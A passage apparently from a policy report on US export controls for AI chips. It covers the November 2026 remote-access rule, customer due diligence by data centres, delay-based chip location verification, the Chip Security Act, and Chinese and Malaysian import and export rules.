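The operator may already have the chips and the customer when it connects the sites. Connecting them can be enough to take the operator over the threshold, so its network engineers, as well as its sales staff, need to know about the rule.

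Such links are already on sale. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a system that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart and presents them to users as one cluster. WhiteFibre developed it because power, land and planning permission limit the size of single sites. Operators abroad face similar shortages, and those that link their sites in the same way will be able to use more of their capacity for a single calculation.

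Ordinary cloud networks are harder to classify. Large providers often copy data between sites for backup and move some work between them when one is busy, without running a single training job across both. Whether this makes the sites a "unified whole" depends on how broadly BIS reads the definition. Morrison Foerster suggested that operators consider separating the computing that serves Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest. Separation makes the total easier to calculate but leaves chips idle when demand is low in one group of customers and high in the other.

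### Changes of use and exceptions

A data centre may have no Chinese customers when its chips arrive and take on a large one later. An in-country transfer includes a change of end use, even if the chips never move. BIS can therefore require whoever makes the transfer, such as the data centre's owner or operator, to apply for a licence when the service to Chinese customers passes the threshold. Morrison Foerster noted that this duty applies even to a company that had no part in the original export.

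Section 744.24 also has no minimum-content exemption, so a covered American chip remains subject to it after a foreign manufacturer builds the chip into a larger system. A reseller of such systems cannot rely on the usual 25 per cent allowance for American content if it knows that someone further along the supply chain will use the systems for a large Chinese customer.

The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception depends on what the customer does with the chips, and an operator may find that hard to confirm. A company could rent 2,000 H200s for product recommendations and later use them to train a language model.

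American ownership exempts a buyer from the new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and the three other listed countries, but not from the rules on remote access. An American cloud company can equip its Malaysian data centre without a licence only if it does not plan to rent more than the threshold amount to customers headquartered in China.

BIS will review applications under section 744.24 case by case. For B200s, this is milder than the policy on sales, because an application to send the same chips to a Chinese company would face a presumption of denial. The policies may differ because an operator in a third country can cut off a remote customer that breaks its conditions, whereas a chip in a data centre in China is hard to recover.

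### Services that were already running

Data centres that were providing significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies before 19 November 2026 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Operators that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", which could stop them from buying more advanced chips. BIS also mentions the Entity List and temporary bans on receiving exports as possible penalties for foreign companies that evade the rule.

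The 90 days cover existing services and do not give exporters extra time to deliver new chips. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a shorter period. It ends on 21 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

The timetable will be difficult for operators with several large customers. They have to trace who owns those customers, calculate the customers' combined access, and decide which sites count as linked. BIS must then process the application in time, because operators need the licence itself by February. Public comments close on 19 January, so many operators will probably have to apply before BIS has answered questions about the threshold.

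### What a customer check should cover

According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the US government already expected data centres, their customers and their suppliers to carry out risk-based due diligence in return for access to controlled technology. The law firm Pillsbury explained that, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) January 2026 policy on chip sales to China, the buyer's customer checks must also prevent unauthorised remote access. The November rule extends the duty to investigate well beyond China, and BIS now expects "robust due diligence" on customers and their owners wherever the data centre is.

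A check at sign-up is not enough, because ownership, workload and the number of rented chips can all change afterwards. The table lists what a careful operator would find out and how each part of the check can go wrong.

| Subject | What the operator should establish | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The ultimate parent, its headquarters, and any control from Macau or a D:5 country | A nominee holds the shares, or the company changes hands after signing |
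| Intended workload | What the customer will train or run, on how many chips and for how long | The customer describes a recommender system and trains a language model |
| Resellers | Who finally uses the capacity, with a contractual right to verify the answer | The reseller refuses to disclose its customers |
| Actual use | The chips in use, the length of jobs and any connection between sites | The customer spreads its work over several accounts |
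| Records | The evidence for each answer and a running total of TPP for Chinese-headquartered customers | Sales and engineering staff keep separate records, and nobody adds up the total |

An operator can monitor how customers use its chips without reading their data. It can normally see how many chips a customer has reserved, how heavily they are used and how much data moves between servers. Hundreds of chips working together for weeks suggest a large training job, even if the contract describes something else. These signs don't reveal what the model is for, and a customer with a legitimate reason for secrecy may produce the same pattern, but they give the operator reason to ask further questions.

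Records matter because the operator may have to show years later what it knew at a given time. The EAR generally require companies to keep export records for five years. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* advised companies to review recent transactions, distributor relationships and their procedures for taking on new customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes its warning signs in the "Know Your Customer" guidance attached to part 732 of the Export Administration Regulations. The *AI Diffusion Rule* added one for cloud providers, red flag 28. It applied when a provider's computing services would help train a model with controlled weights for a company headquartered outside a list of favoured countries. BIS thought this created a substantial risk because the weights are digital. The flag depended on the control entry for model weights, which BIS removed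 in November 2026, but a large training job for a customer with obscure ownership is still an obvious reason for caution under section 744.24. So is a request to split one order among several newly formed companies, or a customer whose planned use does not match the number of chips it wants.

Even a careful operator sees only its own part of a customer's activity. A Chinese laboratory could rent 700 H200s from each of five unrelated providers, for a total of 3,500 chips and about 55 million TPP. Every provider would be below the threshold and, if the sites were not linked, none would need a licence. The laboratory could not easily train one very large model this way, but it could run a finished model at all five sites. If it connected the sites itself, they might become linked data centres without any of the providers knowing.

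### The dispute over earlier deployments

In the November rule, BIS also commented on the legal status of earlier data centre deployments that Chinese-headquartered companies had used remotely. Morrison Foerster called these assertions "significant but contestable". They matter because a licence for future service does not excuse a past violation, and some operators signed large contracts with Chinese customers well before the rule appeared.

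The operators' best argument comes from the 2009 and 2014 opinions. US export controls did not previously bar data centres from offering remote access to places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence, according to Wiley Rein. An operator that bought its chips lawfully and rented them out was acting on BIS's stated position. The new rule's design supports this view, since BIS would hardly have needed a new section, a threshold and a 90-day transition if the law already prohibited ordinary rentals.

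The government can cite the headquarters requirement of November 2023, which already covered sales of advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. When BIS confirmed that requirement in May 2026, its reprieve for existing data centres covered only "bona fide" operators. BIS also directed companies to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations. Greenberg Traurig thought this might mean BIS expects exporters to review past transactions.

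Whether the chips needed a licence under the 2023 requirement probably depends largely on who their end user was. A data centre that divides its capacity among hundreds of customers is naturally the end user of its own equipment. This is less clear for an operator that bought a cluster to a Chinese company's specifications, rented all of it to that company for years and let it manage the servers. BIS could argue that the chips were meant for the Chinese company from the start and therefore needed a licence. The old opinions dealt with computing capacity as a service, so they offer weaker protection to an arrangement that resembles a purchase.

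Operators must decide before February how to handle this uncertainty. To get a licence, they have to describe their existing service to the agency that may consider it unlawful. If they end the service instead, they lose the customer and may still face questions about having provided it.

### The effect on Chinese laboratories

Chinese developers turned to foreign data centres because they could not buy the best American chips for use at home. In November 2026, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that the US government was restricting chip rentals while American AI companies acted against other methods Chinese developers rely on.

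Chinese developers may keep some of their overseas capacity, because BIS may grant licences and smaller rentals remain lawful. The early commercial effect was still large. AIAIAI.FYI reported that by 5 December SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of that business may return if BIS approves the licence applications.

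The rule will affect some companies more than others. Alibaba warned that it could affect some of its data centre expansion abroad (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). But Alibaba also designs its own AI chips, and much of its cloud unit's AI revenue comes from China. Revenue from its AI cloud and computing services grew by 53 per cent in the July to September quarter, to about $9 billion, and Alibaba spent $7.6 billion on capital investment in the same quarter. A smaller laboratory without its own chips or data centres has fewer alternatives.

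SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may move training to China and use overseas data centres for inference, which means running a finished model for users. The threshold encourages this division because training a large model requires many closely connected chips, while inference can be spread across sites that each stay below 12,000,000 TPP. Laboratories could train at home on Chinese chips, H200s imported under licence, or smuggled chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. If that is right, the rule will slow Chinese training less than the loss of overseas capacity alone would suggest.

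### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

BIS based section 744.24 on its existing powers over exports and transfers. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would give it more direct authority. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the Act would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to items subject to the EAR. Widespread concern about a gap in BIS's authority over remote access helped the Act pass the House.

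With this power, BIS could license remote access itself, without having to find an export, a re-export or a change in the chips' end use. It could probably also regulate rentals of chips inside the United States, such as those in a Virginia data centre, because items in the country are generally subject to the EAR. Data centres would also find it harder to argue that BIS had stretched a law about shipments to cover a service.

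The Act would not settle how much access is too much or how to count linked sites. BIS would still have to write those rules, and providers would still have to identify their customers. The new power would apply to future access, so it would not resolve the argument about deployments that predate it.

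## Verifying where exported chips are

The limits on chip sales and rentals depend on chips being at the locations listed in the exporter's paperwork. BIS can send officials to check, but its budget is small for the number of chips abroad and its technology is outdated. Researchers and members of Congress have therefore looked for checks that need fewer government visits. One uses the travel time of a network signal to calculate a chip's maximum possible distance. The defence bill now before Congress would require some form of check.

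### Records, visits and returned chips

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. The table gives the paper's ratings.

| Check | How it works | Main weakness | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment records | An auditor follows a sample of chips through invoices, carriers' tracking data and warehouse records | Smugglers can forge documents | Low |
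| On-site inspection | An inspector compares serial numbers on the racks with an inventory | Costly, and staff can stage a false display | High |
| Video inspection | Fixed cameras, or staff who follow an auditor's live instructions, show the equipment | AI-generated video could replace the real feed | Medium |
| Random return | The owner must quickly send a chosen chip to a US office | Needs a register of chips and trained staff abroad | High |
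| Signal delay | A server times the chip's reply to a message | Works only when the chip is running and connected | High |

Inspectors need an accurate inventory to check a site's chips against. BIS knows how many chips exporters have shipped to a customer over time, but not how many a site holds today. Its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, though it does require them from data centres it has approved in advance as "validated end users".

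Inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm in advance who will meet them, look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment runs.

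Random returns would let BIS check where chips are without visiting data centres. BIS would pick a serial number at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. An owner whose chip was already in China would struggle to meet the deadline. The burden on honest data centres looks small, since they already replace faulty chips. One study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found a replacement rate of about 0.45 per cent a year. No export authority uses this method yet. Embassy staff would have to learn to recognise replicas and switched serial numbers.

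### How the delay method works

Satellite positioning is a poor way to locate AI chips because its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The delay method uses the chip's ordinary network connection instead:

1. Before export, the manufacturer registers the chip's identity, which depends on a secret cryptographic key stored inside it.
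2. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its key and sends back the result.
4. The server checks the signature. Because the challenge is new, a recording of an earlier reply will not pass.
5. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.
6. Other landmark servers do the same, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where all their circles overlap.

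The conversion is simple:

Maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If a server receives a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Each additional millisecond adds 100 km to the limit. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (2026) uses the same figure to identify false claims about the locations of computers on the internet.

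The reply time needed to rule out a chip being in China depends on where the server is. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 km away. A chip that replies to a server in Bangkok in the same time could be in China, because the southern edge of Yunnan is only a little over 800 km away. Ruling out China from Bangkok would require a reply within about 8 milliseconds.

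### Why delay cannot prove an exact site

The calculation gives a circle, and the chip could be anywhere inside it. The circle is usually larger than it needs to be because cables go around mountains and undersea obstacles, busy networks slow data down, and equipment inside the data centre adds further delay. These reasons come from *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper by the American Security Fund (ASF), an advocacy group, and GeoComply, a company that sells location-checking technology.

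A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one proves little because the chip may be far away, its connection may be poor, or its operator may be delaying the reply. A deliberate delay can hide a chip's position, but it also makes the area where the chip could be suspiciously large. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) suggests that regulators could treat this as a warning sign. They would need to decide how large an area is too large, and how long an operator has to fix a bad connection before an inspector visits.

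Engineers can draw a smaller circle by assuming a more typical network speed. Earlier research found that signals travelled no faster than four-ninths of the speed of light on all but 0.04 per cent of measured internet paths. At that speed, a 10-millisecond reply puts the chip within about 670 km instead of 1,000 km. This estimate is less certain, since a chip with an unusually direct connection could appear closer than it is.

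That trade-off helps explain a disagreement about evasion. ASF and GeoComply say nobody can make a chip look closer to a server than it is, while Avellar and Grunewald warn that unusually fast links can mislead the system. ASF and GeoComply are right if the circle is based on the maximum speed in fibre and the reply really comes from the chip. Avellar and Grunewald's warning applies when the system relies on typical speeds.

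The key ensures that the reply comes from the right chip. If someone copied it, another device near the server could answer while the chip ran elsewhere. ASF and GeoComply describe the key as "unextractable", but Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its chip security to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access. Extracting the key would take highly specialised tools, which a state-backed buyer might have. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that stronger physical protection of the key would make location checks much more trustworthy.

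The servers need protection too, because whoever controls one can falsify its measurements. ASF and GeoComply propose that the servers regularly measure how long signals take to travel between them, to detect a server in the wrong place.

Even a well-protected system cannot get a reply from a chip in a crate or a warehouse, and smugglers typically divert chips in transit, according to Transformer. The check can still reveal the loss later if someone keeps a register of when and where each chip should come online.

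### Tests on real chips

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, rented Nvidia chips from cloud providers and checked whether network delays matched the advertised locations. They also tested whether the method would reject decoy sites around the world.

| Rented machine | Reference points used | Smallest circle (radius) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
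| Machine in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Rejected 9 of 11 decoys, but accepted Reykjavik |
| Nvidia V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the stated site; rejected all 11 decoys |
| Nvidia B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the stated site; rejected all 11 decoys |

The B200 result was better than the V100's because the B200 had a much closer reference point, which replied in 0.79 milliseconds. The researchers discarded a 169th reference point because its reply was too fast to be physically possible from its registered location. A regulator that relied on public reference points would have to deal with such errors.

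These experiments timed the connection to the machine that housed the chip, without a signed reply from the chip itself. To identify the chip, Alpay and Alpay measured small differences in how quickly its parts reach memory. The operators also had no apparent reason to interfere. The tests show that delay can locate a cooperative data centre to within a country or better, but they don't show how well the method works against a smuggler.

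Tee and Happel studied how to identify chips but did not measure their location. They rented 24 H200s and ran a program whose pattern of results differs slightly on each chip because of tiny manufacturing differences. Across 480 runs, the program matched a result to the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and 100 per cent of the time when they used the better of two runs. This "fingerprint" might replace a key that an attacker could copy.

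However, the fingerprinting method is not ready for use in a delay test. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a 1 per cent variation would add 29 milliseconds of uncertainty, equivalent to 2,900 km. The researchers have also not yet shown that fingerprints stay stable as chips age, heat up or move.

Engineers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100 using servers from Google's cloud, according to Transformer. Avellar and Grunewald call this prototype "rudimentary". They estimate that developing the chip software would cost under $1 million, and that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, at about $25,000 per server. These sums are small compared with chipmakers' profits, but they are estimates for a system that nobody has yet run worldwide.

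### What Nvidia's own software does

Nvidia built a location feature before any law required one. In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported that the company had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Customers could choose whether to install it. TechInformed explained that the tool would estimate location partly from how long the chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reported that the company planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips, and that China's cybersecurity agency had already questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors.

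Fleet Intelligence, the product now on general release, seems to do less. Nvidia says data centres can install a free program that reports on their chips' temperature, power use, faults and configuration. The program can read data but not change the machine's settings, and anyone can inspect its source code. Operators can view their chips by site, but they group the machines themselves when they enrol them. Nvidia's description does not mention estimating location from signal delay.

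Fleet Intelligence can also verify that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its built-in software. It runs this check daily or on request, but only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. The H200, which the United States may license for China, belongs to the older Hopper generation, which the check does not cover. An exporter could use Fleet Intelligence to keep a better inventory, but a smuggler can decline to install it.

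### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make verification compulsory. It is part of the same defence bill as the AI Overwatch Act, and Congress had not enacted that bill as of 9 December 2026. The bill was due before the House Rules Committee that day and would then go to both chambers for final votes, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The president would still have to sign it.

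The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, sets out detailed terms, though negotiators may have changed some of them since. It covers AI chips in entry 3A090, computers in 4A090, related ".z" products and "substantially similar" items, if companies design or market them for data centres. It does not apply to chips in the United States. For chips already abroad, the duty appears to begin only when someone re-exports or transfers them.

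Each covered chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it to a country under a US arms embargo or to another country the Commerce Department names. The amendment lists four types:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic confirmation by an American-headquartered company that it still controls all the chips, or by another organisation the department considers reliable;
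- location checks by signal delay, using secure software;
- any other method that gives the department significant confidence.

The department could require different methods for different regions and companies. It would have 210 days after enactment to report to Congress on the options, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to issue a final rule. If the president signs the bill this month, the first requirements could come as late as December 2027. Breaking them would carry the same penalties as other export control violations.

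These terms are looser than those of the original bill, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025.

| Subject | 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Method | Location verification | Audits, confirmations, signal delay or another method |
| Reporting | Companies must report credible information about diversion or tampering | The department may require a report when a check fails |
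| Later improvements | Assessment after one year; department must require them if appropriate | Assessment after two years; department may require them |
| Disabling chips | Senate version orders a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips work | No instruction to require a kill switch |

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal background, quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. In that version, the final rule "includes" a reporting requirement. In the June version, it "may include" one, which leaves the choice to the department. A report would be due whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. If the department imposes the requirement, it would catch more cases than waiting for credible information about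 smuggling.

### Claims for and against the Act

Supporters say the Act would make smuggling riskier without exposing customers' secrets. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, states in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill forbids kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The June amendment is weaker, saying only that nothing in the section directs the department to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which would limit the chip outside an approved area. The department would not have to impose either, but another clause preserves its other export control powers.

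The group also says that location data would stay with companies unless they had a problem to report. But the amendment would allow the department to keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and to require companies to supply the information. Inspectors need something like this record to know what they should find. It would not reveal what a chip was computing, but it would give the government much more information than the group suggests.

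Its claim that signal delay can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (roughly 80 km) is realistic only when the chip is near a landmark server, because the reply must arrive within 0.8 milliseconds. In Alpay and Alpay's test, the B200 met that limit but the V100 did not. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, claims only country-level precision. That is often enough to detect diversion to China, but it may not be enough near China's borders.

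The June text lets the Commerce Department choose the verification method, although Dorsey says companies could choose their own. ASF and GeoComply expect signal delay to become the main method, which would create a market for services like GeoComply's. The department could instead rely on audits, but these might do little if operators know when to expect them. Rehman notes that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced.

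Chipmakers object mainly to the cost and the untested technology. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a technical review before any legislation. The June amendment partly addresses this request by requiring an assessment and public consultation first, but both must fit within the one-year deadline. Trade groups also argued that data centres without an outside network connection could not comply, which the audit option addresses.

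The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that the security mechanism proposed in the 2025 bill could give attackers a way in, and expected it to require extra components and slow chips down. The later text gives less reason for concern because it does not direct the department to require hardware changes for location checks or anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity. But any new software can contain flaws. Manufacturers would probably use the same software on chips sold in the United States, so a flaw could affect American data centres even though the Act does not cover them.

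Critics also fear that foreign customers will distrust monitored chips and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. The Action Fund expects sales to rise, because the United States could safely sell to more countries if it knew where the chips were. The amendment asks the department to recommend ways to relax export controls for chips with these mechanisms, but does not relax any itself. It lets the department waive the requirements only if the department finds that they unduly burden American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security, and that its other powers have not dealt adequately with competing foreign chips.

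A chip's correct location reveals little about who is using it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy gives the example of a server in Singapore, which could belong to Google's cloud or to a Chinese shell company training a model. If a Chinese laboratory secretly rented H200s in Johor, every chip would still be at its licensed location. The amendment directs the department to study ways to detect illegal access as well as diversion, but its compulsory requirement covers only diversion. Detecting the laboratory's secret rental would still depend on the data centre's customer checks.

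## Following the rules of the country that receives the chips

A chip can reach the address on its American licence and still need permission from the government there. The United States mainly wants to keep advanced computing power away from Chinese companies and foreign militaries, but the receiving government may have different aims. China wants equipment that no foreign government can interfere with and customers for its own chipmakers. Malaysia and Singapore want to keep their data-centre and trading business without becoming smuggling routes. The Gulf states accept American security conditions so that they can place large orders.

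### China's review of equipment for critical infrastructure

China's main published law on buying foreign computing equipment is the Cybersecurity Law. It applies to operators of "critical information infrastructure", such as power grids, banks and telecoms networks, and requires a government review of purchases that may affect national security. The Cybersecurity Review Measures, which took their present form in February 2022, cover high-performance computers, servers and cloud services. The review has four stages:

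1. The operator assesses the risk before it buys. If the purchase may affect national security, it sends its analysis and the draft contract to the Cybersecurity Review Office, part of the Cyberspace Administration of China.
2. The office decides within 10 working days whether to open a review.
3. It completes a preliminary review within 30 working days, or 45 in a complex case.
4. Other ministries reply within 15 working days. If they disagree, a special review follows, which normally takes another 90.

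A simple case can therefore take 11 weeks and a disputed one nearly eight months.

Reviewers at the Cyberspace Administration of China consider whether an outsider could control or disrupt the equipment, and whether politics or trade disputes could interrupt its supply. American AI chips do badly on supply, whatever their technical quality, because the US government has changed its export rules so often. The supplier must also promise not to use the product to control the customer's equipment illegally. In May 2023, the agency announced, without giving technical details, that memory chips from the American company Micron had failed a review, and told critical infrastructure operators to stop buying them.

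A private AI laboratory that does not run critical infrastructure has no duty to seek this review when it buys chips. China has restricted such buyers mainly through unpublished instructions.

### The H20 affair and the unpublished limits

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden ways to reach or control the chip. In a published notice, the agency told the company to explain the risk and supply evidence. It cited calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and claimed that American experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches.

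The notice contained no test results. The Chip Security Act had been before Congress since May 2025, which gave the agency some reason to worry about future chips, but the bill is weak evidence about a chip that Nvidia had designed well before then. The timing also suggests a commercial motive. Two weeks earlier, Nvidia had announced that the US government would let it resume H20 sales. In September, the Financial Times reported that the agency had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China, although the agency had published no accusation against that chip.

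Two further limits are known only from the press. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centres with any state funding must use Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. The Financial Times had reported a month earlier that customs officers were checking chip shipments at major ports, first to enforce the instructions against Nvidia's China-specific chips and then to catch smuggled chips.

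| Chinese measure | How it is known | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity review | Published law | Covers purchases by critical infrastructure operators |
| Questioning over the H20 | Published notice | Required an explanation from Nvidia; did not itself ban the chip |
| State-funded data centres | Press reports | Excludes foreign AI chips from new projects |
| Customs checks | Press reports | Stop chips that buyers are not supposed to import |
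| H200 approvals | Press reports | Admit limited numbers for named companies |

A foreign supplier can plan for the published review, which has criteria and deadlines. It cannot easily plan for an instruction that officials give its customers in private, and it may learn of the instruction only when orders stop.

### H200s in late 2026

China's treatment of Nvidia's H200 chip changed several times in 2026. In mid-January, Reuters reported that customs officials had told shipping agents the chip could not enter the country. Later that month, it reported that China had conditionally approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. But in July, a senior US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

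The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, and that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but it has its own customs border with the mainland, so a chip there has passed American controls but not yet Chinese ones.

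The number of H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong is uncertain. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) gave an estimate of 600,000 in mid-November, but Nvidia's sales figures make that hard to believe. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, whereas a university's October purchase listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan (roughly $60,000) each. The real stock is probably much smaller, unless large shipments fell outside that quarter or came from other sellers.

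The United States has approved far more AI chips for China than suppliers have delivered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reported that BIS licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the records a House committee released in November mark them "Approved, not shipped". On 17 November, Nvidia told analysts that it was no longer shipping these chips to China. Even with American approval, a Chinese buyer therefore still needs its own government's consent and a supplier willing to ship.

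### Malaysia's permit for chips that leave

Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, but since 14 July 2025 it has controlled chips leaving the country under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a law against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) imposed the controls under the law's "catch-all" clause, which covers goods that are not on the regular control list but might be used in a weapons programme.

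Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* noted that Malaysia's category 3U090 mirrors entry 3A090 in the US regulations, so an exporter can use the same TPP and performance density calculations for both. The rules are much less clear about when the exporter must notify the ministry, because three official texts differ.

| Official text | When the exporter must act | Chips covered |
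|---|---|---|
| MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) | It knows or reasonably suspects a link to weapons of mass destruction | Any origin, above the thresholds |
| MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) | Every export, transhipment or transit | US origin |
| MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* | The chip meets the thresholds, or the exporter cannot tell | Any origin, above the thresholds |

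According to the law firm Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), on a plain reading of the directive, an exporter with no reason to suspect a link to weapons need not give notice. A sale to a Chinese internet company for an ordinary chatbot might then fall outside the control, although Washington most wants to stop such sales. But the legal definition includes transactions with anyone engaged in weapons work, so a buyer's other business could matter. Notifying the ministry in every case is safer, since a company can be fined up to RM10 million even for an unintentional breach.

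Exporters give notice by emailing an assessment form to the ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before the chips move. The form covers the chips, the end user, the intended use and the route. The secretariat then tells the exporter whether it needs a permit. The same procedure applies in free trade zones, where the ministry treats an unclear onward destination as a warning sign. Companies with an approved internal compliance programme may apply for one permit covering several shipments.

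This control can catch a chip at the port, but it does not cover who uses the chips that stay in the country. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that Malaysia does not require data centres to identify their end users. People in the industry estimated that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services, which is far looser than BIS's new remote-access threshold of only about half a megawatt of H200s.

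### Malaysia's response in November 2026

The American rule of November 2026 and accusations against the cloud company Megaspeed pushed Malaysia to look beyond its ports. Megaspeed denies diverting chips. On 10 November, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Malaysia was not investigating Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, because there was no credible evidence or foreign request. Nine days later, AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that Malaysia was investigating the unit. A deputy minister told parliament that customs would help the government review chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

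Washington then put seven companies, including Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and another Malaysian firm, on a trade blacklist that bars them from buying advanced chips. Malaysia advised data centres not to host these companies, lease space to them or provide them with services, as CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reported. The advice covers rack space and services, which the blacklist does not, but it is not a legal ban.

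The government is also considering a law to monitor data centres. Anyone who wants to build one would disclose its operator, its location and the number of AI chips it will import, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* reported that officials would use electricity readings to detect missing chips, and warned that power use varies and that the plan lacks physical audits. Large thefts would be easier to detect this way than small ones. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so if 10,000 chips never arrived, power use would be about 7 megawatts lower than expected, which an official could notice. If 500 were missing, the difference would be 0.35 megawatts, which normal changes in customers' workloads could easily hide in a 100-megawatt data centre.

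### Singapore

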